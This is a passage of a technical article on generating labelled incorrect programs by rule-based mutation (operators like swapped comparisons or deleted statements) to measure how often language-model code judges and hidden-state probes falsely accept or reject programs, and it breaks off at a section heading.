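# Testing code judges with rule-based mutants: how to make labelled incorrect programs and what they can show

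## Why code judges are tested on programs with known faults

A code judge is a system that decides whether a computer program does what its specification asks, usually without running the program. The specification is usually a few sentences of ordinary language, and the program is increasingly one written by a language model. To find out how many mistakes a code judge makes, and what kind, an experimenter needs some programs known to be correct and some known to be incorrect. Correct programs are easy to find because programming benchmarks usually include a solution to each task. One way to make incorrect programs is to edit correct ones by a fixed rule, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Software testers call the result a mutant, and have used mutants since the 1970s for a different purpose, which is to measure how good a set of tests is.

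### What goes into a judge and what comes out

A code judge takes a specification and a program as input. Its output varies, and the simplest form is a verdict on whether the program is correct. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five language models whether a Python function met a written requirement, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. In the hardest version of *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the model chooses among nine verdicts, which separate programs that do not compile from programs that crash, run too long, give wrong answers, or do several of these on different inputs.

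Other judges return a number. Some are models that engineers have trained to score programs. Others are probes, which read the score off a language model's internal states. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, studied probes of this kind. As a language model processes a program it computes long vectors of numbers, its hidden states. In the simpler of the two methods that the study compared, the experimenter averages these vectors over a set of correct programs, averages them again over a set of incorrect ones, and subtracts:

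$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

The difference $v$ is a direction in the space of hidden states. A new program with hidden state $h$ gets the score $\langle h, v\rangle / \|v\|$, which is how far $h$ extends along that direction. A higher score should mean the program is more likely to be correct.

Turning a score into a verdict requires a cut-off. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided choosing one by using the scores to compare programs for the same task, either in pairs or by picking the best of four candidates. This suits a programmer who has several attempts and wants to know which to read first. It is less useful to someone with a single program, because a comparison ranks one candidate first even when all of them are bad.

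People should run tests where good ones exist. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that tests are often incomplete or missing, that the model that wrote the program sometimes also wrote the tests, and that running them takes a lot of computation when a model proposes many candidates. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a user, especially a non-expert, has one program and cannot work out what its output should be. Such a user lacks a test oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is right or wrong. Asking a language model for tests does not help much, because models tend to write wrong or incomplete checks even for correct code, so the user has only the specification to trust.

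### Two kinds of error

A judge can call an incorrect program correct, which is a false acceptance, or call a correct program incorrect, which is a false rejection. Jin and Chen counted both on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, by pairing a correct solution to each task with a buggy one. With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024, and well behind current ones) produced these counts:

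| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 121 | 43 (false rejections) | 164 |
| Incorrect program | 4 (false acceptances) | 160 | 164 |

The false rejection rate uses only the top row (43 out of 164, or 26.2%), and the false acceptance rate uses only the bottom row (4 out of 164, or 2.4%). Neither row gives any information about the other, so a test of a judge needs both correct and incorrect programs.

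Jin and Chen's next step shows why a judge should be tested on both correct and incorrect programs. They changed the prompt so that the model also had to explain each rejection and repair the code. GPT-4o then rejected all 164 incorrect programs, as would a judge that rejected everything, but its false rejections of correct programs rose from 43 to 120. Its total of right verdicts fell from 281 to 208 out of 328. An experimenter who had collected only incorrect programs would have seen an improvement and adopted the new prompt.

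Combining the two rows into one accuracy figure again hides the distinction. GPT-4o's 281 correct verdicts give an accuracy of 85.7%. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which GPT-5.3-Codex, a newer OpenAI model, judged formal specifications (mathematically precise statements of what a program must do) that it had written itself. The judge rejected 26 of the 336 specifications that passed the benchmark's checks and accepted 49 of the 191 that failed them. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 85.8%, but the balance of errors was reversed, with a false rejection rate of about 8% and a false acceptance rate of about 26%. The material differs too much to rank the two models, but the balance of errors would matter a great deal to anyone using a judge as the last check before releasing software.

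Accuracy also depends on the mix of programs. In the easiest version of Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, which has only three possible verdicts, about one program in ten is correct. A judge that always answered "it compiles but has errors" would be right on 81.18% of the programs, compared with 84.30% for GPT-4o.

All of these figures assume that the labels are correct, which is risky when the counts are small. If four of the 164 "buggy" programs in the table were really correct, and they were the four that GPT-4o accepted, its false acceptance rate would be zero and the four errors would be in the labels. Zhao and colleagues took their labels from test results, and worried that a program that passes a handful of tests might fail a stricter set. They therefore kept only problems with more than 20 tests at the easiest level and more than 80 or 40 at the two harder levels, which left 457 of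 5,000 problems.

### Where the incorrect programs come from

Model errors are the incorrect programs that language models write while trying to solve a task. Zhao and colleagues collected theirs by having 16 models attempt the same 5,000 problems. Human submissions come from contest sites such as Codeforces, which the same group estimated had gathered about 270 million solutions to about 9,800 problems. People also write faults by hand, as they did for the buggy HumanEval solutions that Jin and Chen used. A language model can also inject faults into a correct program when told to. A tool can make rule-based mutants without a person or a language model writing the fault. It takes a reference program (the one that the experimenter treats as correct) and applies a mutation operator, a fixed rule for one kind of small edit, at one place in it.

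Errors made by language models show why mutants are useful. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a HumanEval task that asks for the sum of the odd values at even positions in a list. A language model's attempt was wrong because it went through the odd positions instead. But the attempt also used a loop instead of the reference program's one-line expression, chose other variable names, and tested for oddness in another way. If a judge ranks the reference program above this attempt, it may have detected the wrong positions, or it may simply favour short programs.

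A mutant of the same reference program could change the condition `idx%2==0` to `idx%2!=0`. For the list 3, 4, 5, 9, counting positions from zero, the reference program returns 3 + 5 = 8, while the mutant and the language model's attempt both return 9. But with the mutant, the experimenter knows exactly where the fault is and that the rest of the program is unchanged.

Mutants also take little work to make. Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 operators to produce 4,566 mutants that failed at least one test from 143 HumanEval tasks, or about 32 per task, without writing any bugs by hand. The procedure is repeatable, because the same rules applied at the same places in the same program give the same mutants. Another laboratory can rebuild the set, or run the rules on a different benchmark and compare the results.

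Developers of bug-finding tools have long faced the same trade-off between known bugs and realistic ones. In *HyperPUT*, Felici, Pozzi and Furia (2024) classify the programs used to test such tools, and the bugs in them, as "organic" (from real development) or "synthetic". Mutation puts synthetic bugs into organic programs. HyperPUT generates the whole program around a planted bug, which makes new test programs easy to produce and records exactly where the bug is and which inputs trigger it. Felici, Pozzi and Furia acknowledge that nothing guarantees in advance that such bugs resemble real ones. The same is true of mutants, so their resemblance to the errors that people and models make has to be measured.

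### The origin in mutation testing

Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in a student paper in 1971, according to Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) made the idea known, as a way to check test suites. When a program passes every test, the programmer can check whether that result means anything by making mutants, which are copies of the program with small deliberate faults, and seeing whether the tests detect them.

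The procedure starts by running the tests on the original program, which must pass them all. A tool then produces the mutants and runs the same tests on each. If any test gives a different result than it did on the original, the mutant is killed. Otherwise it survives. In Jia and Harman's example, the original program returns 1 if both numbers are positive (`a > 0 && b > 0`). The mutant has `||` in place of `&&`, so one positive number is enough. If the test suite tries only the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both programs give the same results and the mutant survives. Its survival shows the programmer that the suite lacks a test in which only one number is positive. Adding the pair (1, −1) kills the mutant, because the mutant returns 1 and the original does not.

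Some mutants survive whatever anybody does, because they behave like the original on every permitted input. These are equivalent mutants. They contain no fault, so the usual measure of a test suite leaves them out:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

If a tool makes 50 mutants, 5 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 36, the score is 36/45, or 0.8.

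### Why small edits were supposed to be enough

A program can be wrong in endless ways, and single small edits cover very few of them. Two ideas were meant to address this limitation.

The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers are competent enough to write programs that are close to correct. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues formalized it in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980). Let $f$ be the function that the programmer was supposed to implement, $P$ the program, $P^*$ the function that $P$ computes, and $\Phi$ the set of programs close to $P$. The hypothesis is that either $P$ is correct ($P^* = f$) or some program $Q$ in $\Phi$ is correct ($Q^* = f$).

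Suppose a set of test inputs $D$ has two properties. First, $P$ gives the right output on all of $D$. Second, every $Q$ in $\Phi$ either computes the same function as $P$ or differs from $P$ on some input in $D$. Then $P$ must be correct. If it were not, by the hypothesis some nearby $Q$ would be correct. $Q$ and $P$ would then compute different functions, so they would disagree on some input in $D$. $Q$ would give the right output on that input and $P$ a wrong one, which contradicts the first property. A finite set of tests can therefore establish that $P$ is correct, provided the hypothesis holds.

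The set $\Phi$ may be enormous. The second idea, the coupling effect, addresses this problem. It holds that tests that catch simple errors tend to catch complex ones as well. Budd and colleagues pose it as a question. Let $\mu$ be a small subset of $\Phi$ that holds only the programs very close to $P$, the mutants. Leaving aside programs that compute the same function as $P$, do tests that distinguish $P$ from every program in $\mu$ also distinguish it from every program in $\Phi$? Where they do, a tester can make single edits and ignore combinations of them.

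The coupling effect is the claim that tests which catch simple faults also catch more complex ones. A version of it has been proved for decision tables, a very restricted class of programs. A decision table lists rules of the form "if these conditions hold and those do not, take these actions". A rule may also mark a condition as "don't care", and a mutant changes one such mark to "yes" or "no". Under several assumptions, tests that kill all the non-equivalent mutants also distinguish the table from every other consistent table with the same conditions and actions, unless the two behave identically. One of the assumptions is that no two rules lead to exactly the same actions. Without it the result fails. In one counterexample, two tables with four conditions agree on eight test inputs, which are enough to kill every mutant of the first table, but differ on a ninth. The coupling effect therefore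 does not always hold, even for programs this simple. For ordinary programs it is an empirical claim, and Jia and Harman cite experiments on small programs that support it.

The competent programmer hypothesis has drawn more criticism. Shape of Code's *Mutation testing* (2021) argues that a program can be close to correct even if its mistakes look nothing like a mutation tool's edits.

### When the judge is under test

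In mutation testing, mutants are used to measure the tests. When a code judge is being evaluated, the tests instead supply the labels against which the judge's verdicts are measured. A surviving mutant, which passes all the tests, shows a tester a possible gap in the test suite, but it gives someone evaluating a judge a program without a trustworthy label. It may be equivalent to the original program, or it may have a fault that the tests missed. Ribeiro and colleagues kept only killed mutants for this reason. Weaknesses in the test suite, which mutation testing is meant to find, are a source of error when evaluating a judge.

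The competent programmer hypothesis is also reversed. The 1980 argument starts from a program that may be faulty and assumes a correct one is close to it, whereas a test of a judge starts from a correct program and uses faulty ones close to it. The reversal does no harm in itself, since closeness is symmetric, but the experimenter now has to assume that the faulty programs a judge will be given in use are also close to correct ones. Many of those programs come from language models, and a hypothesis about competent human programmers doesn't directly support that assumption for them.

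The coupling effect transfers least well to code judges. It is a claim about test inputs, and a test runs the program, so it exposes any fault that changes the output on its input, regardless of the fault's size or how the code looks. A judge that only reads the code can misunderstand either the program or the specification. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that their models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 14.1% of them the model had invented a requirement, and in 11.7% it had misread one. Such errors cannot arise while a program is being run against fixed inputs and expected outputs. A judge might therefore catch every swapped operator and still accept a tidy program that solves a slightly different problem from the one specified, and no theorem about test data rules this out.

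## Choosing the edits: arithmetic, relational, constant and control-flow operators

Mutants contain only the faults that the mutation operators can make, so the choice of operators limits what a test of a judge can show. The 20 operators that Ribeiro and colleagues used for Python fall into three families. The table gives their example of each edit (BOR's is in words) and the programmer's mistake it most resembles.

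| Family | Code | Edit | Example | Mistake it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and relational | AOR | replace an arithmetic operator | `a + b` → `a - b` | wrong formula |
| | AOD | delete an arithmetic operator | `a + b` → `a` | forgotten term |
| | AOI | insert an arithmetic operator | `a` → `a + 1` | off-by-one error |
| | ROR | replace a relational operator | `a == b` → `a != b` | wrong comparison |
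| | BOR | replace a bitwise operator | bitwise "or" → bitwise "and" | bits combined wrongly |
| | NEG | negate a value | `x` → `-x` | wrong sign |
| Variables and constants | CR | replace a constant | `x = 5` → `x = 6` | wrong threshold or starting value |
| | VCR | put a constant for a variable | `return x` → `return 0` | hard-coded value |
| | CVR | put a variable for a constant | `return 0` → `return x` | special case handled wrongly |
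| | VVR | put one variable for another | `a = b` → `a = c` | two names mixed up |
| | CRN | put `None` for a new object | `Node()` → `None` | object never created |
| Control flow and logic | SD | delete a statement | `x = 1; y = 2` → `y = 2` | forgotten step |
| | COR | replace a logical operator | `a and b` → `a or b` | conditions combined wrongly |
| | COD | delete a logical operator | `a and b` → `a` | forgotten condition |
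| | UOI | insert "not" | `if x:` → `if not x:` | inverted test |
| | UOD | delete "not" | `not x` → `x` | forgotten "not" |
| | RC | force a condition | `if a:` → `if True:` | missing check |
| | RVM | return nothing | `return x` → `return None` | result never returned |
| | TR | return true | `return x` → `return True` | placeholder left in |
| | FR | return false | `return x` → `return False` | placeholder left in |

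The arithmetic edits imitate mistakes programmers make in formulas, such as adding instead of subtracting, leaving out a term or counting one too many. The program usually still runs and returns the right kind of number, so a reader has to work through the formula to notice the error.

Replacing a relational operator can imitate two mistakes with very different effects. Changing `a < b` to `a <= b` changes the result only when `a` equals `b`, while changing it to `a >= b` reverses the result every time. If `a` and `b` are random whole numbers from 1 to 100, the first edit changes one result in a hundred. PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, has a separate mutation operator for each, and its developers note that tests generally detect the reversals more easily. An experimenter who reports a single figure for "relational replacement" should therefore say which replacements it includes.

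Edits to variables and constants put the wrong value in an otherwise correct line of code. Replacing a constant imitates a wrong threshold, index or starting value. Replacing one variable with another imitates the common mistake of copying a line and forgetting to change a name in it.

The control-flow edits mostly imitate omissions, such as a skipped step or a missing check. Dropping one half of an "and" most resembles misreading the specification, because the resulting program solves a simpler version of the task. The three edits to return values are cruder. They resemble a placeholder that the programmer never replaced, and they discard whatever the function computed before the return.

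The letter codes do not have fixed meanings. In Ribeiro and colleagues' list, UOI inserts a "not", but in PIT it adds one to a variable or subtracts one from it. irradiate's *Mutation Operators*, a catalogue from the maker of a Python mutation tool, records a similar inconsistency for COD, which in the older Python tool MutPy removes a "not" but does not delete either half of an "and". Readers therefore can't be sure what the edits were if a paper gives only the codes.

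### Five edits to one program

The HumanEval task mentioned earlier, to sum the odd values at even positions in a list, is number 121 in the benchmark. The body of its reference program is a single line, which goes through the list, keeps the values that meet a condition and returns their total. The condition is:

`if idx%2==0 and x%2==1`

Here `idx` is the position, counting from zero, and `x` is the value there. The `%` operator gives the remainder after division, so the program keeps odd values at even positions.

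Here are five mutants of it, with their results for the list 3, 4, 6, 9, 5. The reference program returns 3 + 5 = 8.

| Mutant | Operator | Program after the edit | What it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | CR | `if idx%2==1 and x%2==1` | odd values at odd positions | 9 |
| M2 | COR | `if idx%2==0 or x%2==1` | every value that is odd or at an even position | 23 |
| M3 | COD | `if idx%2==0` | all values at even positions | 14 |
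| M4 | ROR | `if idx%2==0 and x%2>=1` | values at even positions with a remainder of at least 1 | 8 |
| M5 | FR | `return False` | nothing | `False` |

M1 contains the same mistake as the language model's attempt at this task, but is written in the reference program's style. M3 is what a programmer might write after overlooking the word "odd" in the task. M4 returns 8, as the reference program does, but testing one list is not enough to determine whether M4 is wrong. M5 returns a truth value where the task requires a number, so a tool that checks types might not generate it.

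The five edits also differ in what a judge has to understand to catch them. M5 is visibly wrong to anyone who knows the answer should be a sum. Catching M3 requires comparing the code with the task and noticing that one requirement is missing. Catching M1 requires knowing both the task and that Python counts positions from zero.

### The default sets of mutmut and PIT

Few experimenters write their operators from scratch. mutmut, a mutation tool for Python, adds 1 to every integer, changes `<` to `<=`, and swaps `break` (leave the loop) with `continue` (skip to the next iteration). Its developers try to make mutations as subtle as possible. Their documentation gives only a few examples, but irradiate, a tool descended from mutmut, has largely the same operators. These also replace "and" with "or", `==` with `!=`, and each arithmetic operator with one fixed alternative.

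PIT has 11 operators in its default set. Six move the boundary of a comparison, negate a comparison, swap arithmetic or bitwise operators, swap increments and decrements, remove a minus sign, and delete calls to methods that return nothing. The other five replace a return value with true, false, zero, null or an empty value such as an empty string.

Neither default set would make more than two of the five mutants above:

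| Mutant | mutmut | PIT, on the same program in Java |
|---|---|---|
| M1, 0 becomes 1 | yes | only with optional operators |
| M2, "and" becomes "or" | yes | no |
| M3, parity test dropped | no | only with an optional operator that replaces the test with "true" |
| M4, `==` becomes `>=` | no, makes `!=` instead | only with an optional operator, makes `!=` by default |
| M5, returns false | no | no, returns 0 because the method returns a number |

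PIT's developers leave an operator out of the default set if its mutants are too easy to detect or too often equivalent. For example, they leave out the operator that replaces a new object with null because even weak tests are likely to crash on the result. They also leave out the operator that forces a condition to be true, because the tests that kill its mutants largely overlap with those that kill mutants from the default operators. They still strongly recommend it to anyone who wants conditions fully tested.

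That last reason is sound for measuring tests but weak for testing a judge. Suppose one test input kills both a mutant with a reversed comparison and one with the condition replaced by `true`. The second mutant adds little for a tester. But a judge reads the programs rather than running them, and a condition that is always true looks odder than a reversed comparison. The judge could easily catch one mutant and accept the other, so an experimenter has reason to include both.

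PIT also has a practical drawback for testing judges, because it edits the Java compiler's byte code rather than the source text. Its developers admit that describing the matching change to the source can be difficult. Someone who wants mutants for a judge to read has to rewrite the rules for source code. Zhang and Zhai (2026) did this in *POSTCONDBENCH* to get faulty programs for testing postconditions, which are statements that must hold when a function returns. They reused mutmut's operators for Python and reproduced PIT's defaults for Java.

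Default sets also change between versions. According to irradiate, mutmut replaces `break` with `return`, but mutmut's own documentation lists `continue`. Each may be right for a different release. Anyone who wants others to be able to rebuild a set of mutants should record the tool's version or, better, publish the list of replacements.

### Faults outside the catalogue

Most of the 20 operators in the first table would work in any language, but they miss some mistakes that are easy to make in Python. irradiate includes several edits that introduce such mistakes, such as removing one end of a slice (turning `x[1:3]` into `x[:3]`), dropping an argument from a call, making a loop run zero times, and swapping related text functions such as `lower` and `upper`. These may be worth adding for benchmarks whose programs handle a lot of text and lists.

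Longer lists are still limited, because somebody has to think of each rule in advance. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, argue that rule-based operators often fail to capture the diversity of real faults. One of the mutants they made with a language model replaces `getRowCount` with `getColumnCount`. The mistake is believable because rows and columns are easy to confuse, but a rule could make this edit only if its author had already paired those two names. Zhang and Zhai had a similar concern about diversity, and added mutants in which a language model rewrote one line.

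A small edit can't turn a program into a different algorithm, or into a careful solution to a misread task, unless the two programs already have similar code. M3 resembles a solution to a misread task only because the reference program happens to check the requirement in a single piece of code that can be removed.

### Why raw counts are skewed

An operator's share of the mutants depends on how many sites it has (places where its rule applies) and how many replacements it makes at each. The condition in the running example has nine sites: four integer constants (2, 0, 2 and 1), two `%` signs, two `==` signs and one `and`. It has no sites for the bitwise operator and no `not` to delete.

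irradiate makes one replacement at each of these sites. Cosmic Ray, another Python tool, tries every alternative in some families. For arithmetic and bitwise signs it has 12 operators and so 11 replacements for each, and for comparisons it has 8 operators and 7 replacements, though it filters out some that do not suit the value on the right. Cosmic Ray's *cosmic_ray.operators package*, part of the tool's documentation, requires an operator to list each change separately even when several fall at the same place. The two tools then give these totals:

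| Part of the condition | Sites | Mutants, one replacement per site | Mutants, Cosmic Ray's replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer constants | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| `%` | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| `==` | 2 | 2 | up to 14 |
| "and" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | up to 45 |

With one replacement per site, constants supply 44% of the mutants and `%` supplies 22%. With Cosmic Ray's rules, constants supply about 18% and `%` supplies about half. The program is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the tools' replacement lists.

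Some of the extra mutants are also duplicates. An optional PIT operator replaces a constant $c$ with 1, 0, −1, $-c$, $c+1$ and $c-1$. Applying it to the four constants in the example gives 24 replacements, but only 15 are distinct edits, because the others repeat an edit or leave the constant unchanged (replacing 0 with −0, for instance). Two of the 15 replace a 2 after a `%` sign with 0, which makes the program crash when it tries to divide by zero.

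Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar imbalance across whole benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks that use external libraries such as numpy and pandas, statement deletion produced about 31% of the mutants. On HumanEval, the most common operator was constant replacement, at about 26.8%. With 20 operators, an even split would give each 5%. These are shares of all generated mutants, before the tests removed any, so the shares among killed mutants may differ.

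The style of the programs probably explains why different operators lead on the two benchmarks. Programs that call libraries tend to be a series of statements (load the data, clean it, draw the plot), each of which can be deleted. HumanEval's reference programs are often short pieces of arithmetic and list handling, like the one above, with several constants in a single statement. Of the 20 operators, 19 had at least one site in HumanEval.

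### Sampling by operator or by task

This skew matters because it carries over into the judge's score. The false acceptance rate over a whole set of mutants is an average of the rates for each operator, weighted by share:

$$R = \sum_o w_o r_o$$

Here $w_o$ is the share of mutants that operator $o$ made, and $r_o$ is the fraction of those mutants that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of the mutants made by statement deletion and 25% of those made by each of 19 other operators. If statement deletion makes 31% of the mutants, the overall rate is 0.31 × 5% + 0.69 × 25% = 18.8%. If every operator has an equal share, it is 24%. Both figures are correct for the same judge, but the first is the acceptance rate across all the mutants in the set, and the second is the average of the operators' acceptance rates.

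Tasks with long programs can also skew the score, because a long program yields more mutants than a short one. Ribeiro and colleagues ended up with 27,928 killed mutants from BigCodeBench. If the experimenter uses them all, a judge may make dozens of related errors by misunderstanding one long program, but only a few by misunderstanding a short one.

Ribeiro and colleagues dealt with the imbalance between tasks by keeping one mutant per task, chosen at random with probability proportional to its operator's frequency. This gives every task the same weight, but common operators stay common. They also fitted their probes on every available mutant, which raised accuracy on unseen pairs of reference programs and mutants from 71.6% to 78.4% on HumanEval and from 83.3% to 85.9% on BigCodeBench. They kept one mutant per task in the test data throughout, so the gain came from the fitting data.

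The experimenter can instead even out the operators by first picking an operator at random from those that have a site in the task, and then picking one of its mutants. The running example has nine mutants from four operators, so picking the operator first raises the chance of selecting the swapped "and" from one in nine, under a direct draw, to one in four.

Equal shares also have a drawback. A rare operator can be applied in only a few tasks, so its mutants all come from the same few programs. If a judge does badly on swapped bitwise operators, the reason may be that the edit is hard to spot or that programs that manipulate bits are hard to read, and too few tasks contain such operators to tell which.

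It is probably most useful to publish the rate and the number of mutants and tasks for every operator. Readers can then calculate $R$ for any mix of faults, including one that matches the errors seen in a particular use. They cannot do this from a single overall rate if the mix is unstated.

### One edit or several

Ribeiro and colleagues made one edit per rule-based mutant, as did Zhang and Zhai. Testers call such a program a first-order mutant, and one with two or more edits a higher-order mutant. Results from single edits are easier to interpret. If a judge accepts M2, the experimenter knows that it missed a wrong "or". If a judge rejects a program with two faults, it may have noticed only one, and the experimenter can't tell which from the verdict alone.

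A program with two faults also gives the judge two chances to notice that it is wrong. If the judge misses each fault 20% of the time, and the misses are independent, it misses both only 4% of the time. A set of higher-order mutants may therefore make a judge look better than it is at spotting any one fault. But incorrect programs written by language models may contain several faults, so testing only with single edits is less realistic.

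The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Nine mutants at nine separate sites give 36 pairs and 84 triples. Ribeiro and colleagues kept about 32 mutants per HumanEval task on average, which would give up to 496 pairs, so in practice the experimenter has to sample. Some pairs are also impossible. M3 deletes the test that M4 alters, so no program can contain both edits.

Edits can also mask each other, meaning that one hides or undoes the effect of another. In the running example, the condition `idx%2==0` selects the even positions. Either changing the 0 to 1 or changing `==` to `!=` makes the program use the odd positions. Making both changes gives `idx%2!=1`, which selects the even positions again, so the program is correct. An experimenter who assumed that two faults always add up to an incorrect program would mislabel it and count a judge's correct acceptance as a false acceptance.

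Masking can also depend on the input. Suppose one edit makes the program use odd positions and another makes it use even values. On the list 1, 2, 1, the reference program returns 1 + 1 = 2. Each edit alone gives 0, so this test kills both first-order mutants. With both edits, the program selects only the 2 in the middle and returns 2, so the double mutant passes the test even though it is wrong on most other lists.

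In longer functions, an edit to the return value can stop earlier code from affecting the result. If a function computes a total over several lines and an edit changes the last line to `return False`, the judge still sees any earlier edit, but only the edit to the last line affects what the function returns.

For these reasons, the experimenter has to run the tests again to label a higher-order mutant, even when they have already killed the mutants made by each edit alone. It also makes sense to report results on higher-order mutants separately from those on first-order ones, because otherwise a change in the judge's score could come from the number of edits rather than their kind.

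## Keeping mutants valid with syntax trees and types

A mutation operator describes an edit, and a tool has to make that edit without breaking the program in some other way. Search and replace is an unreliable way to change `+` to `-`, because a plus sign may add two numbers, join two strings or sit inside a comment. A mutant that can't run is certainly incorrect, but a judge can reject it without considering what the program was meant to do. Many tools therefore edit the syntax tree (the tree of expressions and statements that a parser builds from program text), and some also check the types of the values involved.

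### Editing the tree

The condition in the running example, `idx%2==0 and x%2==1`, has this tree:

```
and
├── ==
│   ├── %
│   │   ├── idx
│   │   └── 2
│   └── 0          <- replace with 1
└── ==
    ├── %
    │   ├── x
    │   └── 2
    └── 1
```

Each operator sits above its operands, so the tree records the order of evaluation without parentheses. Replacing the 0 with 1 and printing the tree as text gives `idx%2==1 and x%2==1`, which is mutant M1. An edit can also replace a whole branch. To make M3, which drops the test for odd values, the tool replaces the `and` branch with the left-hand `==` branch below it.

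The whole procedure is short:

```
for each node in parse(source):
    for each operator that applies to the node:
        for each replacement that the operator offers:
            tree = parse(source)
            put the replacement at the node's position in tree
            mutant = print(tree)
            if mutant compiles and is not a repeat:
                save mutant, operator and position
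```

Parsing the source again for every mutant ensures that each contains a single edit. The simplest tools apply an operator to any node of the right kind, so the rule that turns "and" into "or" needs only an "and" node. Stricter tools also check names and types before applying an operator.

Python's built-in `ast` module provides most of what a mutation tool needs. It parses the source, replaces nodes and writes the tree out again. Alimadadi and Gharachorlu (2026) built PyTation, the tool described in *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python*, on this module. PyTation stores each possible edit as an operator name, a position in the file and any extra details the edit needs. The operator and position are worth keeping for every mutant, because without them nobody can report a judge's errors by operator.

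The last step should compile the program, not just parse it. Python's parser accepts a `break` outside any loop, but its compiler rejects it. Tree edits can also produce text that doesn't parse. If a tool deletes the only statement in a loop, it must replace it with `pass` (Python's "do nothing" statement), because Python doesn't allow an empty loop body. Printing a program from its tree also discards comments and layout, so the experimenter should print the reference program the same way.

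### Text, trees and bytecode

The main alternative to using a tree is to treat the program as plain text. *An Extensible, Regular-Expression-Based Tool for Multi-Language Mutant Generation* (Groce, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) describes universalmutator, which takes a list of search patterns and replacements. It needs no parser, so it is easy to extend to a new language. *Syntax Is All You Need* (Deb, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later version covers a dozen languages in about 2,200 lines of code, while PIT has almost 60,000 for Java alone.

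However, many of the edits break the program. A badly written rule turns `x++` into `x-+`, or replaces an `if` line with `pass`, which makes the indented lines below it a syntax error. A rule that changes `while` to `if` also renames any function called `whileFoo`. On a Python program that implements a search tree, Groce and colleagues got 799 valid mutants, 493 invalid ones (38%) and 17 that duplicated another mutant or the original. The tool compiles each Python mutant and discards those that fail to compile.

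Deb and colleagues tried to reduce this waste with Comby, a program that matches brackets and distinguishes code from strings and comments without fully parsing the language. They compared it with plain search patterns on six source files in each of four languages. The table gives their totals for Python and Java, along with published figures for other tools.

| What the tool edits | Tool | Language | Invalid mutants | Meaning of "invalid" |
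|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | universalmutator, plain patterns | Python | 46% | module fails to load |
| Text | universalmutator with Comby | Python | 40% | module fails to load |
| Text | universalmutator, plain patterns | Java | 82% | fails to compile |
| Text | universalmutator with Comby | Java | 72% | fails to compile |
| Tree | Cosmic Ray | Python | 2% | cannot be parsed or run |
| Tree | Major | Java | 2.4% | fails to compile |
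| Bytecode | PIT | Java | 0% | fails to compile |

The Cosmic Ray figure comes from Alimadadi and Gharachorlu, who ran the tool on 11 open-source projects. The figures for PIT and Major, a tool that works inside the Java compiler, come from *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024). PIT edits the compiler's output, after the compiler has checked names and types, and filters out mutants that would not compile. Rewriting PIT's rules for source code, so that a judge can read the mutants, removes both safeguards.

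These studies used different programs and definitions, so only the large differences in the table mean much. Java's rates are probably higher partly because its compiler rejects type errors as well as syntax errors. Loading a Python module doesn't run the code inside its functions, so a function that subtracts one string from another loads without an error.

Rejected mutants take some computing time but can't distort a judge's score, because the judge never receives them. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses universalmutator on Java, just counts the ones that fail to compile. Bad mutants that pass the compiler are a bigger problem, and they are more common in Python.

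A text edit can also compile but make a different change from the one the experimenter wanted. One of universalmutator's rules increases a number by writing `+1` after it. Applied to the first 2 in the running example, it gives `idx%2+1==0`. Python evaluates `%` before `+`, so this adds 1 to the remainder. The sum can never equal 0, so the program returns 0 for every list. A tree tool replaces the 2 with `2+1`, and its printer adds the parentheses needed to keep that meaning, giving `idx%(2+1)==0`. This selects every third position, and for the list 3, 4, 6, 9, 5 the program returns 3 + 9 = 12.

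Two tools can therefore apply the same mutation operator at the same place and produce different mutants. If a text tool changes `*` to `+` in `a - b * c`, the result is `a - b + c`, while a tree tool produces `a - (b + c)`. With `a = 10`, `b = 2` and `c = 3`, the original gives 4, the text edit gives 11 and the tree edit gives 5.

### Python constructs that need special handling

Trees solve the problem of precedence but leave others, such as chained comparisons. In Python, `0 < x < 10` means `0 < x and x < 10`. The tree holds the chain as one node with a list of two signs, so a tool that handles only one sign per comparison misses the second. A tool that treats `0 < x` as a separate expression may print `(0 < x) < 10`, which is always true because Python counts true as 1 and false as 0. The safe method is to change one sign in the list at a time.

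A mutation tool should skip docstrings, the strings at the top of functions that describe them. The syntax tree treats a docstring as an ordinary string statement, so constant replacement and statement deletion both apply to it. Deleting a docstring normally produces an equivalent mutant. Editing one can be worse in HumanEval, where the docstring contains the task description, because the edit could change the specification that the judge reads without changing the program.

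Default arguments cause trouble because Python evaluates them when it defines the function, before the parameters have values. In `def top(items, n=10)`, replacing 10 with `items` makes the module fail to load. Replacing 10 with 11 is valid, but it affects only calls that leave `n` out, so tests that always supply `n` cannot kill the mutant.

A function definition can include type hints, which state what type each parameter should have. Alimadadi and Gharachorlu describe a case where Cosmic Ray changed the hint `str | None` (text or nothing) to `str << None`. The tests caught the change, but it has nothing to do with the function's logic. Versions of Python before 3.14 normally evaluate hints while defining the function, so an edit like this can crash a program before any test calls the function.

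### Four levels of validity

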